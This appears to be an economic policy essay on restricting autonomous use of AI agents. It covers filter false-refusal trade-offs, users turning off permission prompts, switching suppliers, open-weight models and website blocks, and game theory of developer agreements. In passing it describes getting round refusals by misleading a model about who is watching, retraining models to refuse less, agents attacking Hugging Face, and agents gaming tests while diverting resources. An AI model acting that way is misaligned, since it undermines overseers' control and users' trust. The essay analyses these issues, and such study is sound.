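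The developer of a hosted model controls the servers that run it, even if the customer controls the harness. OpenAI now has a "Control Room" that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of a stop command, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The control is part of the system that serves the model and doesn't depend on each job's own shutdown mechanism. A developer could use a similar control on customers' agents, but not on an open-weight model running on someone else's computers.

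OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) recommends combining several safeguards so that one can fail without disaster. By November, the company was monitoring its strongest models in most internal and external settings and isolating them during training. A joint restriction could also combine methods. For example, it could let anyone run short jobs with a check on each action, and require verification and monitoring for longer ones.

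### How wide to make the exemption

Whichever methods the developers choose, they have to decide how many harmless jobs to stop to catch one more forbidden job. The next table adds more invented error rates to the example of a million jobs. It counts each stopped harmless job as a $38 loss, the amount the small firm loses when it has to pay a programmer.

| Rule | Forbidden jobs that run | Harmless jobs stopped | Total loss | Loss per additional forbidden job stopped |
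|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1,000 | 0 | $0 | |
| Loose filter (catches 70%, wrongly refuses 0.1%) | 300 | 999 | $38,000 | $54 |
| Medium filter (90% and 1%) | 100 | 9,990 | $380,000 | $1,700 |
| Strict filter (99% and 10%) | 10 | 99,900 | $3.8 million | $38,000 |
| Blanket refusal | 0 | 999,000 | $38 million | $3.4 million |

Widening the exemption lowers the cost but lets more forbidden jobs through. A loose filter is worthwhile even if a forbidden job does only modest damage. Moving from a strict filter to a blanket refusal stops ten more forbidden jobs, at a cost of $3.4 million each. That might be worth it if one of the ten would have shut down a power grid, but not if they would have deleted a few companies' files.

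The table overstates how well the filters work, because it doesn't account for changes in how forbidden jobs look. If developers exempt test pipelines, people with forbidden jobs will disguise them as test pipelines, and the filter will catch fewer of them. The developers may then have to make the filter stricter, as Anthropic did after the Amazon researchers' discovery, and it will again block more harmless jobs. Campbell and colleagues add that attackers can choose models that don't refuse, so false refusals mainly affect people who follow the rules.

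Exemptions also make a joint restriction harder to check. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards interrupt Claude Code users about 60% less often per session than the previous ones. It attributes the drop partly to more precise classifiers and partly to a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities. If a developer in a joint restriction announced only that its model refused less often, its rivals couldn't tell whether it had built a better filter or had started to allow what the others still refused.

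## What do customers do when autonomous use is blocked?

Even with careful exemptions, the model will refuse some jobs that customers want done. A customer can drop the job or pay a person to do or supervise it. If the limit is only a setting, she can loosen it. She can also move to another developer's model, or run an open-weight model on computers she controls.

Nobody has observed customers choosing among these options after a blanket refusal. The closest cases involve programmers who turn off permission prompts, Claude subscribers who lost cheap access to outside agent tools in 2026, and shoppers whose agents were blocked on a website that autumn.

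### What the choice depends on

In the example of the small firm with failing tests, an agent's repair is worth $48 to the firm after model fees, a repair by a model that fails more often is worth $43, and a programmer's repair is worth $10. Suppose that moving to a rival's model takes 20 hours of work at $60 an hour, or $100 a month spread over a year, and that setting up an open-weight model takes twice as long.

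| Choice | Value per repair | Set-up cost per month | Net value, 100 repairs a month | Net value, 5 repairs a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply and pay a programmer | $10 | $0 | $1,000 | $50 |
| Loosen the setting | $48 | $0 | $4,800 | $240 |
| Use a rival's equally good model | $48 | $100 | $4,700 | $140 |
| Run an open-weight model that fails more often | $43 | $200 | $4,100 | $15 |

If the firm needs 100 repairs a month, complying is by far its worst choice. If it needs five, it would gain only $90 a month by switching to a rival, so it might not bother, and it would lose money by using an open-weight model instead of the programmer.

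Even a much worse open-weight model can be worth using when the alternative is a person's time. If its repairs were worth only $15 each before fees, instead of $45, the busy firm would still do slightly better with it than with the programmer. This assumes that a bad repair does no damage, which is reasonable for a test pipeline but not for a payment system.

The risk of a legal penalty can reverse the result. If a law backed the restriction, the busy firm would gain $3,100 a month, before any fine, by running an open-weight model instead of complying. With a 1% chance of getting caught each month, the fine would have to exceed $310,000 to outweigh that gain. Breaching a supplier's contract usually carries a milder penalty, such as a closed account, which matters little to a customer who is leaving anyway.

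### Loosening the setting

Customers readily loosen approval settings when the software lets them. Until mid-August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans asked by default for approval before the agent ran many shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). Users can write a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had done so by June 2026, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

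Few users seem to have written only narrow rules, such as one that allows just the command for running tests. About 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command to a language interpreter such as Python. Anthropic treats the two as nearly equivalent because a Python script can also delete files or send data elsewhere. If both figures are shares of all active users, as they appear to be, about 1.5% of users wrote only narrow rules.

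Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either turned on the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure counts people who clicked once, months ago, so a better measure of habit is that 25% of interactive sessions begin with permission prompts turned off.

Anthropic published these numbers to argue for auto mode, its automatic check on risky actions, but they count what users did and don't depend on Claude's judgement. They also fit the experience of Gusto, a payroll company that adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks altogether. Some customers may therefore keep a restriction they would otherwise switch off if the safeguard is less annoying. While auto mode is on, it ignores the broadest of the users' own rules, which apply again as soon as the user changes mode.

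When a programmer turns off Claude Code's prompts, she changes the harness, with Anthropic's permission, and the model would have run the command without them. She can't turn off a trained refusal that way. She would have to mislead the model about who is watching, and might have to find a new wording each time the developer retrained it. Many people who click "don't ask again" would not go to that trouble, particularly if the contract forbade it. So the 62% is better evidence of how many people dislike interruptions than of how many would evade a refusal.

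The pressure could also be stronger under a refusal. A programmer at her desk can answer a prompt in seconds, but a company whose overnight job never starts loses the whole night's work.

### Changing supplier

Anthropic's dispute with its subscribers began with OpenClaw, an open-source harness that keeps agents running around the clock. Claude subscriptions cost $20 to $200 a month, and some subscribers used them to run agents that consumed hundreds or even thousands of dollars' worth of computing beyond what they paid, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026). On April 4, 2026, Anthropic stopped letting subscriptions cover this use. In an email to customers quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026), Anthropic attributed the change to the "outsized strain" on its systems.

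Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) explains that Claude still worked in OpenClaw if customers paid by use, so Anthropic had in effect raised the price of running agents continuously. The increase was steep for heavy users. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, one subscriber put the metered cost of an assistant at $25 to $50 a day and called it unacceptable. That is $750 to $1,500 over a 30-day month, compared with at most $200 for a subscription.

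OpenAI took the opposite position. In *A pelican for GPT-5.5 via the semi-official Codex backdoor API*, Willison (2026) quotes a March 30 post in which OpenAI's Romain Huet said he wanted people to use their ChatGPT subscriptions "wherever they like" and named several outside tools, including Claude Code. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, whom OpenAI had recently hired, confirmed that OpenAI officially supported such use. Willison thinks OpenAI saw an easy way to win goodwill, but the policy predates the April limit. Cline's *Introducing OpenAI Codex OAuth*, from January, describes how users of Cline, another coding agent, could already sign in with an OpenAI subscription.

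In May, Anthropic announced a compromise that nearly separated attended from unattended use. From June 15, interactive work would draw on the ordinary subscription limits. Third-party agent tools, jobs on GitHub and the `claude -p` command, which CI systems use to start Claude Code, would draw on a separate monthly credit worth $20 to $200. When the credit ran out, all three would stop working unless the customer agreed to pay API prices.

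VentureBeat reported that Theo Browne, a developer with a popular YouTube channel, said people who used certain outside tools would get 25 times less from their subscriptions, and that a former Meta engineer wrote that the change made him more optimistic about OpenAI. Other customers said they were switching to Codex, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex.

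Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) confirms that Anthropic paused the change on June 15, the day it was due, and that `claude -p` and third-party apps still drew on subscription limits. In October, Anthropic added API credits to several plans without taking that access away. The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026) suggests that Anthropic feared losing customers during a possible price war and shortly before it sold shares to the public. Those motives are plausible, but The Decoder inferred them. Anthropic said only that it was working to fit the plan better to how people used it.

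Some limits on outside tools remain. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* bars other companies from offering a Claude login in their own products or routing their users' requests through subscriptions. A subscriber may still sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code that another company hosts.

Surveys by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, are better evidence of what developers did than social media posts, because a customer who announces that she is leaving may not leave. *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026) covers more than 10,000 professional developers in January, and *AI Coding Agents* (2026) covers more than 15,000 between May and July.

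| Tool used at work | January 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18% | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% | 21% |
| Codex | 3% | 16% |
| Cursor | 18% | 12% |
| Google Antigravity | 6% | 6% |

Claude Code's share more than doubled over a period that included both the April limit and the May announcement, so if any users left because of OpenClaw, many more arrived. This growth is weak evidence of what a refusal would do, because the April limit did not affect people who used Claude Code itself, and Anthropic withdrew the broader change before it took effect. Codex grew proportionally faster, and some of that growth may have come from annoyed Claude subscribers. The survey doesn't show whether it did, because developers often use several tools and a new Codex user may have kept Claude Code.

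The survey is stronger evidence that developers can change tools quickly. Only about 3% used Claude Code at work in the spring of 2025. In China, Cursor's share fell from 28% to 16% between January and the summer of 2026. JetBrains concludes that a tool's quality now matters more than how well it fits with a company's other software. JetBrains has an interest in that conclusion, because it sells a product that lets developers switch between agents. A model that refused to work overnight would be a worse tool for anyone who needed overnight work, even if it wrote code well during the day.

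Developers who depend most heavily on agents would lose the most from a broad restriction. According to JetBrains (2026), 32% of developers who mainly use Claude Code generate over 80% of their code with agents, as do 42% of those who mainly use Codex. Many of these agents probably work while someone watches, so not all of this use is autonomous.

Customers may be able to switch to another model fairly easily. *赛博义父终于扛不住了* (梁, 2026), an article on OpenAI's treatment of Codex users, quotes an independent Chinese developer who considers the cost of migration fairly low. He says the code and documents that build up over time stay with the customer. This is one person's view, and a company that has tuned and tested an unattended pipeline around one model would have more to redo than someone who types requests by hand.

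The same developer describes people who won't switch even when their supplier tries to keep them out. Anthropic does not offer Claude in mainland China and closes accounts there, yet programmers he knows still discuss how to keep using Claude Code reliably. Other models are easily available to them, so they seem to think the difference in quality is worth the risk of a ban.

OpenAI also cut its quotas on September 29. According to outside estimates in 梁's article, its $200 plan then covered about $7,000 of API use a month, down from $14,000. On October 31, it began to meter ChatGPT and Codex use together, and in early November it closed many accounts that people had shared or bought cheaply through resellers. Subscribers who left Anthropic over a limit on heavy use could have met a new limit at OpenAI within months. Both companies limited use without any agreement because both were short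 of computing power. Developers would have no such shared reason to refuse autonomous use, since if one refused, its rivals could gain customers by still allowing it.

### Running an open-weight model

Axios reported that after Anthropic's April limit, some OpenClaw users looked into running models on their own computers. In July, Hugging Face's staff ran an open-weight model after commercial models refused to help them.

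Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models lag the best closed ones by about four months. A customer who switches to an open-weight model may lose little by that delay if the work is sorting invoices or repairing simple tests. The loss would be larger for jobs that only the newest models can finish, which tend to be the long ones that people most want to leave running.

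If an open-weight model were trained to refuse autonomous use, the customer could retrain it to refuse less. A small firm without the skill could download a version that someone else had retrained. The firm would then take on work that a developer normally does, such as maintaining the model and watching for misuse, and it would have no supplier to blame if the agent caused harm.

Open-source harnesses make it easier to switch models, because a customer can keep the same harness. JetBrains found that 7% of developers used OpenCode, an open-source coding harness, at work. Some of them may not use open-weight models, since OpenCode also works with OpenAI subscriptions.

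A joint restriction therefore can't leave customers with less than the best open-weight model can do. Developers could agree to stop publishing models, but they couldn't recall the ones customers had already downloaded. Those models would fall further behind as closed models improved. If they were four months behind when publication stopped, they would be about 16 months behind a year later, assuming closed models kept improving at the same pace. A customer who needed unattended work would then have to choose between an old model that did it and a much better one that required a person.

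### When websites turn agents away

In September 2026, Meta released Muse, a personal agent that shops, books appointments and reads email for its user. By October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up, according to UA.News' *Amazon and Meta discuss Muse AI agent's access to online store*. Many soon found that even when Muse was willing to do a job, it could fail because someone else refused to deal with it.

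Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent on the night of September 20, after Meta declined its request to remove Amazon's store from Muse. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (The Business Times, 2026) describes pop-ups telling shoppers that Muse violated the site's terms. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, objecting that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta denies that Muse can see passwords or payment details.

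Other companies gave different reasons, or none. JPMorgan Chase's chief financial officer said that some agents move money by using logins that customers share and reading the bank's pages. He called this "not secure" and said the bank blocks it where it can. Infobae adds that the broker Charles Schwab also blocks agents from accounts, and that Yelp admits only those that pay for its data. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* reports that Delta has no system for outside agents to book flights, but does not confirm that the airline blocks them deliberately.

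Amazon also had a commercial motive. It has its own agent, Buy for Me, which buys products from other brands' websites, and it earns $68.6 billion from ads that shoppers may never see if they send an agent. Google, which also offers agents, may have blocked a rival's too. Reddit users complained that it had blocked accounts that used Muse, but the reason given was suspicious activity, so this may have been an ordinary security check.

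Such checks stopped even agents that the websites allowed. Walmart had agreed to work with Muse, but its human-verification tests still interrupted some purchases, which Walmart said it had not intended. Zillow, a property website, acknowledged that its defenses against data scraping sometimes catch agents it permits. To the user, such a mistake looks the same as a ban. These mistakes resemble false refusals by AI models and have a similar cause. The software can't reliably distinguish a customer's agent from a fraudster's.

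Walmart and Meta responded by building a separate way for Meta's agent, Muse, to shop at Walmart. Digiday's *Walmart is letting Meta’s Muse shop its shelves* describes a connector, due in late November, that lets Muse search, fill a cart and pay. The customer either approves every purchase or sets a limit, such as $100, below which the agent can buy without asking. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, lets compatible agents submit an order after the buyer confirms it. Both arrangements keep most of the convenience of having an agent shop.

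There is little sign that shoppers abandoned Amazon over the block. The Business Times notes that people mostly used agents to research products, so Amazon was unlikely to lose much business soon. A blocked shopper could comply by finishing the purchase by hand in a few minutes. Switching agents would not have helped much, since users reported that agents from OpenAI and xAI also failed on Amazon. Shoppers could switch stores instead, and Amazon risks losing sales and advertising if agents become a common way to buy.

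Shoppers who try to evade a block could face legal trouble. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) describes an August ruling by a US appeals court in Amazon's case against Perplexity, an AI company whose browser also shops for its users. The court threw out an order against Perplexity and held that the shopper, not the company that supplies the agent, is the one accessing the site. The ruling weakened Amazon's case under anti-hacking law, but the wider dispute is unresolved, and the shopper has still accepted Amazon's terms. JPMorgan has also warned that customers who hand over their logins could be responsible for what an agent does.

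Meta and Amazon had more reason to negotiate than their customers had to switch. On November 25, Herrera (2026) reported in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* that the companies were in talks, mainly about advertising and search. They had not reached a deal.

Customers may respond differently to a built-in refusal than to these blocks. Amazon's block covers one shop, so Muse can still read its user's email or buy from Walmart, whereas a model that refused autonomous use would refuse everywhere. A website's block also applies to every agent it detects, whichever model the agent uses, so customers can't avoid it by switching developers or retraining an open-weight model, which would be the obvious ways to avoid a built-in refusal. A shopper who finishes a purchase by hand loses a few minutes, but a company with thousands of unattended jobs would have to hire people,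 so the calm among Amazon's customers is weak evidence of how businesses would react.

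## When does it pay a developer to break a joint restriction?

A company that can't run its agents overnight has a reason to look for a developer that will let it. If every developer has agreed to refuse, the first to break the agreement can win customers from all the others. Its rivals will probably notice eventually and drop their own restrictions, which brings back the danger the agreement was meant to prevent.

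Breaking the agreement pays if the developer earns enough before its rivals notice, or if it would lose little when the agreement ends. Economists have long studied this problem in price cartels, and in 2026 several applied similar reasoning to AI. Their economic models mostly concern how fast companies develop AI, not whether AI models refuse unattended work, so they are only analogies.

### The condition for keeping the agreement

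Suppose several similar developers agree that their models will refuse autonomous use. Each month, a developer gets one of three payoffs:

- R when every developer restricts
- T when it alone sells autonomous use while the others restrict
- P when nobody restricts

The discount factor, d, is the value today of a dollar that arrives next month. At d = 0.99, that dollar is worth 99 cents. Suppose the other developers take k months to notice a breach, and then they all drop the restriction for good, a threat economists call a grim trigger.

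A developer that keeps the agreement gets R every month, which is worth:

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d)

A developer that breaks it gets T for k months and P from then on:

T × (1 − d^k) / (1 − d) + P × d^k / (1 − d)

Keeping the agreement pays at least as well if R / (1 − d) is no smaller than this sum. Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) and rearranging gives:

d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

T − R is what the developer gains each month by cheating, and T − P is how much its monthly payoff falls when the others respond. Slower detection makes d^k smaller, because a later punishment matters less today. If R is less than P, the agreement fails however fast detection is, because d^k can't exceed 1.

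As an invented example, suppose a developer's monthly revenue is 60 when everyone restricts, 100 when nobody does, and 150 when it alone sells autonomous use. On revenue alone, it would rather have no agreement. But if avoiding the danger is worth 50 a month to it, R rises to 110:

d^k ≥ (150 − 110) / (150 − 100) = 0.8

The agreement holds if the other developers would notice a breach within about 22 months at d = 0.99, or within about four months at d = 0.95. A developer with d = 0.95 values a dollar received a year from now at 54 cents today, perhaps because it could run out of money before then.

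If avoiding the danger is worth only 30 a month, R is 90 and the fraction is 1.2. Faster detection can't deter a breach, because the developer would be better off if the agreement ended.

These calculations assume that a single breach brings back the whole danger at once, so the defector loses the 50 as soon as it starts selling. If the other developers' restraint still protects the defector, breaking the restriction is more attractive.

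| Value of avoiding the danger | How much of it the defector keeps until the others notice | R | T | Fraction | Longest delay at d = 0.99 | Longest delay at d = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | None | 110 | 150 | 0.80 | 22 months | 4 months |
| 50 | Half | 110 | 175 | 0.87 | 14 months | 3 months |
| 50 | All | 110 | 200 | 0.90 | 10 months | 2 months |
| 30 | None | 90 | 150 | 1.20 | No agreement | No agreement |

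The grim trigger may also be too strong an assumption. After a breach, each developer would do better with the agreement restored (110 a month) than without it (100), so the others might forgive the defector. If the defector expected them to restore the agreement after a year, the longest tolerable delay in the table's first row would fall from 22 months to less than three.

A defector might also keep some of the customers it won. If it earned 110 a month instead of 100 after its rivals followed, it would lose nothing by ending the agreement, and even a short period of undetected cheating would be profitable.

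But revenue overstates what a developer gives up. Agents that run all night use a lot of computing power, and some of Anthropic's subscribers used far more than they paid for. If 25 of the 40 in lost revenue would have gone to computing costs, the developer gives up only 15 in profit, and the agreement could be worth having even if the developer valued the danger at 20.

### Why a price cartel is easier to hold together

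In a price cartel, competing firms agree to charge more than they otherwise would. Suppose each firm earns 100 a month under competition, 120 in the cartel and 150 by secretly undercutting the others. The fraction is (150 − 120) / (150 − 100) = 0.6, so at d = 0.99 cheating is profitable only if it goes undetected for more than four years.

A cartel raises its members' revenue, so ending it punishes even members that care only about money. A restriction on autonomous use lowers each member's revenue from 100 to 60, so a return to open selling would give each of them 40 more. The threat to end the agreement therefore deters only developers that value avoiding the danger more than the revenue they give up. A developer that doesn't believe in the danger would be glad if a rival broke the agreement first.

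*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game with the same feature. Each player gets 1 per round when both are safe, 2 when both are unsafe, and 2.4 when only that player is unsafe. Without any risk, two unsafe players do better than two safe ones, which game theorists call Deadlock. Over the whole race, each player can expect 59 if both are always safe. If both are always unsafe, each can expect 68 times the chance of not losing everything. Mutual safety therefore has the higher expected payoff only if the chance of losing everything is above about 13%.

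Cartels also have to catch cheaters. In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), the economist George Stigler argued that a cartel's main problem is secret price cuts. A firm seldom sees a rival's private discount, so it has to infer one when it loses customers unexpectedly. Discounts to a few large buyers are easier to hide than discounts to many small ones, because a price cut advertised to everyone also reaches rivals.

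A developer that openly sold autonomous use to thousands of small firms would have little chance of hiding it. A rival could open an account, start a job in the evening and see whether the model had finished it by morning. A private contract with one large bank would be harder to find. Losing customers would be a poor clue for the rival, because programmers change coding tools quickly for many other reasons.

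A developer could hide its own use of agents even more easily, since no customers could reveal it. This use could also be valuable, since researchers at companies such as Anthropic already rely heavily on agents. A company that secretly kept its research agents running while its rivals stopped theirs could build better models and keep them after the agreement ended.

A developer that starts selling autonomous use gets a smaller head start, because its rivals already have capable models and only need to remove the refusal. That could take weeks, whereas catching up with a better model could take months. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which is about agreements between states, argues that an agreement is most stable when the first party to break it gains the least. By that test, a restriction on what developers sell should be more stable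 than a pause in research, provided it can also cover their internal agents.

### How much is the danger worth to one developer?

A developer in the example has to value the avoided danger at more than 40 a month, or 40% of its unrestricted revenue. Suppose the only danger it counts is a disaster that would destroy the company. At d = 0.99, a company that earns 100 a month forever is worth about 10,000. It would give up 40 a month to avoid a 0.4% monthly chance of disaster, or about 5% a year. At d = 0.95, the company is worth only about 2,000, and the chance would have to be about 22% a year. Impatient developers are harder to keep in the agreement because they care less about both future punishment and a disaster that would end their future profits.

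A developer may also care about harm to other people. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that the people who run and work for AI companies have motives besides profit, and describes the assumption that they seek only profit as a kind of worst case. But if profit does dominate, a developer will undervalue harm to others, such as the July attack's harm to Hugging Face.

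A developer also has less reason to restrict its models if its rivals cause most of the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, but each lab's work creates only a third of the risk. A lab that slows down therefore takes on the whole delay but removes only part of the risk, and it becomes less likely to win the market.

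In Gan's main scenario, the three labs race and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized their joint payoff would reduce the chance to 6%. If only one lab slowed to that rule's pace, its rivals would slow only partly, and the chance would fall to 57%. The labs wouldn't keep a voluntary pledge to move at the common pace, because each would gain by speeding up again.

These percentages describe a scenario and aren't forecasts. The 75% starting risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With a starting risk of 25%, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Gan also leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoffs, so the model can't estimate the main cost of refusing autonomous use.

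An earlier paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), also models teams that compete to build powerful AI first and can go faster by neglecting safety. Adding teams can make the race more dangerous. Giving teams more information about one another's abilities can too, because a team that knows it is only slightly behind may take a risk to get ahead. But each team chooses its level of safety only once, so no team can punish a rival for cheating. In a lasting agreement, teams can punish cheating, but only if they have information about their rivals.

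### When a small coordinated cut helps

Even when every firm would benefit from less use of AI agents, it is possible that no firm will cut its own use. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a November paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models this problem among firms that use agents.

Each firm in the model installs computing capacity and hands it to an AI agent. The agent does some useful work and diverts the rest of the capacity to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without delivering the software that the test was meant to check. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the greater the chance of a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output:

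Chance of a common loss = 1 − e^(−ξX)

X is the total diverted capacity, and ξ measures how sensitive the risk is to X. Each firm is too small to change X noticeably, so it treats the risk as fixed when deciding how much capacity to install.

Under certain conditions, firms then install too much capacity, and a small coordinated cut makes people better off. This is partly because diverted capacity directly raises the chance of a loss. A higher chance of loss also makes useful work less rewarding to an agent relative to its test score, so the agent diverts more capacity. When all firms expand, they also compete for workers and push up wages, which makes useful work less profitable and encourages more diversion.

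These effects can reinforce one another. In one numerical example, the same economy can settle with agents diverting about 3%, 35% or 87% of their capacity. With the paper's parameters, the chance of a common loss is about 14% at the lowest level and 99% at the highest.

Cutting AI capacity can also do harm. When Pinter adds another sector, and final products need both software and devices, expanding AI capacity in the device sector can make software scarcer and more valuable. Software agents then do more useful work, so total diversion falls. In that example, firms install too little capacity in one sector, and a small charge on AI capacity raises welfare in one sector but lowers it in the other. A restriction that treats all industries alike could therefore be worse than one that varies by industry.

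Pinter had no measurements of agents' tendency to divert resources, so he asked leading AI models for plausible values. Their central estimates implied little diversion and little extra danger from the common risk. These estimates are weak evidence, but they don't support a large cut at present.

Pinter also doesn't examine whether firms would keep to a coordinated cut. A small cut should be easier to keep to than a large one, because a firm already at its most profitable level of capacity loses very little profit by going slightly below it, and so gains very little by cheating.

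A narrow restriction on autonomous use could have the same advantage. Suppose it applies only to the riskiest jobs, leaves each developer with revenue of 96 and prevents danger worth 20. A lone defector earns 104 and still gets the full benefit of 20 until the others notice. R is then 116, T is 124 and the fraction is one third. At d = 0.99, the agreement can hold even if cheating goes undetected for about nine years, compared with ten months for the blanket refusal under the same assumption. But a narrow restriction is harder for rivals to check.

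### Would developers restrict if they were sure of the others?

In the example, a developer that values avoiding the danger at 50 still gains by cheating, because it gets 150 a month instead of 110. If it values avoiding the danger at 100, it gets 160 when everyone restricts and 150 if it breaks the agreement and brings the danger back, so it has no reason to cheat, even in secret.

This is an assurance game, in which each player wants to cooperate if it is sure the others will. But if a developer that restricts alone earns only 30 and gets no protection from the danger, it will prefer to sell autonomous use like its rivals and earn 100. All the developers may then keep selling it, even though they would all prefer to stop together.

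Some AI executives talk as if they were in this position. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed that he would prefer such a pause, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. An executive can say this without committing to anything, and both were talking about developing AI, not about what customers may do with it.

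Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and most of them correspond to parts of the example:

| Condition | In the example |
|---|---|
| Large shared gains from cooperation | A high R |
| Large shared losses if everyone defects | A low P |
| Little advantage from cheating | A small gap between T and R |
| Little exposure if the others cheat | A developer that restricts alone earns well above 30 |
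| High trust | Each developer expects the others to restrict |

The condition for d^k assumes that the developers have already begun to cooperate, so it doesn't include trust or exposure. Those matter more for whether an agreement starts.

The assurance view depends heavily on how much danger a single defector creates. If one defector brings back all the danger, a developer that values avoiding that danger at more than 90 has no reason to cheat. But if five equal developers each create a fifth of the danger, a lone defector loses only a fifth of the protection. It would have to value avoiding all the danger at more than 450, or four and a half times its unrestricted revenue, to have no reason to cheat.

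In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger depends only on the most advanced firm. When the risk is high enough, each of two firms wants to stop if and only if the other stops. If each can see at once what the other does, both stop at or before a certain level of technology. If they learn this too slowly, they may race forever. They may also race forever if each doubts that the other is rational, and if the doubt is strong enough, that is the only outcome.

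Faster detection doesn't always help in this model. At moderate levels of trust, it can tempt each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop. Stopping is also irreversible in the model, so a firm that has stopped can't cheat later. But a developer could remove a trained refusal at any time, which would make a restriction on autonomous use harder to trust.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow firms to start again. Two firms choose how fast to improve their AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the better AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. At low risk, they can't sustain a safe pace. At intermediate risk, either racing or a safe pace can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. At high risk, a safe pace can last, but a permanent race can't, because the leader would gain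 by slowing down for a while even if its rival never slowed down.

In one intermediate case, a leader whose rival always races gets a payoff of 0.3396 if it slows down briefly and 0.3448 if it races too, so it does slightly better by racing. If the rival would also slow down once it caught up, both firms would do better by slowing down than by racing.

The same paper includes a grim trigger, in which both firms race forever after any departure from the safe pace. As long as the risk is low enough for the threat to be believable, this works only if each firm prefers the safe pace to a permanent race, which matches the requirement that R be at least P. When firms can hide new models until release, a firm also gains by cheating if it can keep a model hidden for longer than a certain time. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this delay.

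The two assumptions seem to fit different dangers from autonomous use. The assurance assumption is more plausible for a catastrophe that one company could cause alone. A single developer's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so one defector can do serious harm. The free-rider assumption seems closer to the truth for ordinary accidents, such as deleted databases. These probably rise with the total number of unattended jobs, so a defector would still be spared many of the accidents that its rivals' restraint prevented.

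### Paying for inspection

Inspection can shorten the detection delay k, but it costs money. A developer in the original example gains only 10 a month from the agreement (110 instead of 100), so it wouldn't pay more than that for inspectors. Suppose inspection costs each developer 5 a month, and a defector keeps paying in order to look honest. R falls to 105 and T to 145, so at d = 0.99 the inspectors would have to find a breach within about 12 months for the agreement to hold, compared with 22 months when there is no inspection cost.

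Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works through the same trade-off for two countries that agree to pause AI development. In his example, each country gets 2.5 from cooperation before the cost of monitoring, 3.2 from a successful secret advance and 1.0 from an open race. If a country's rival detects the advance in time, the open race resumes. Cheating doesn't pay if the probability of timely detection is at least:

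(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%

This is the same fraction as in the condition for d^k, but here it is a probability instead of a limit on delay. Detection doesn't have to be nearly certain, but at exactly 32%, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

Gan argues that such an agreement gets harder to keep even if both countries comply. Computing power grows during the pause, so a country that starts to cheat later can advance faster, and its rival has less time to respond. The weaker country would need 12 months to catch up in secret at the start, but less than six after two years. More monitoring can make up for the lost time, but eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this point to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from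 starting. The payoffs are invented, so the direction of these changes is more informative than the dates.

A restriction on autonomous use could also weaken over time. If better agents raised unrestricted revenue by 2% a month while everything else in the original example stayed the same, P would exceed R in about five months. The danger might also grow, and the agreement would last longer if developers' concern about that danger grew as fast as the revenue they were losing.

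### Compensation

Developers won't all put the same value on avoiding the danger. Suppose one values it at 70 a month and another at 30. When both restrict, the first gets 130 and the second gets 90. The second would prefer no agreement, but if the first pays it 20 a month, both get 110.

If the less worried developer receives its payment of 20 each month while it cheats, T rises to 170 and the longest tolerable delay at d = 0.99 is about 15 months. If it is paid only after an inspection confirms that it complied, T stays at 150 and the longest tolerable delay is 22 months.

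Compensation between the developers can't make an agreement worthwhile if it leaves them worse off in total. If both valued the danger at 30, neither would gain from the agreement, so neither would have anything to share. A government could pay them instead, since it would also count the harm to everyone else.

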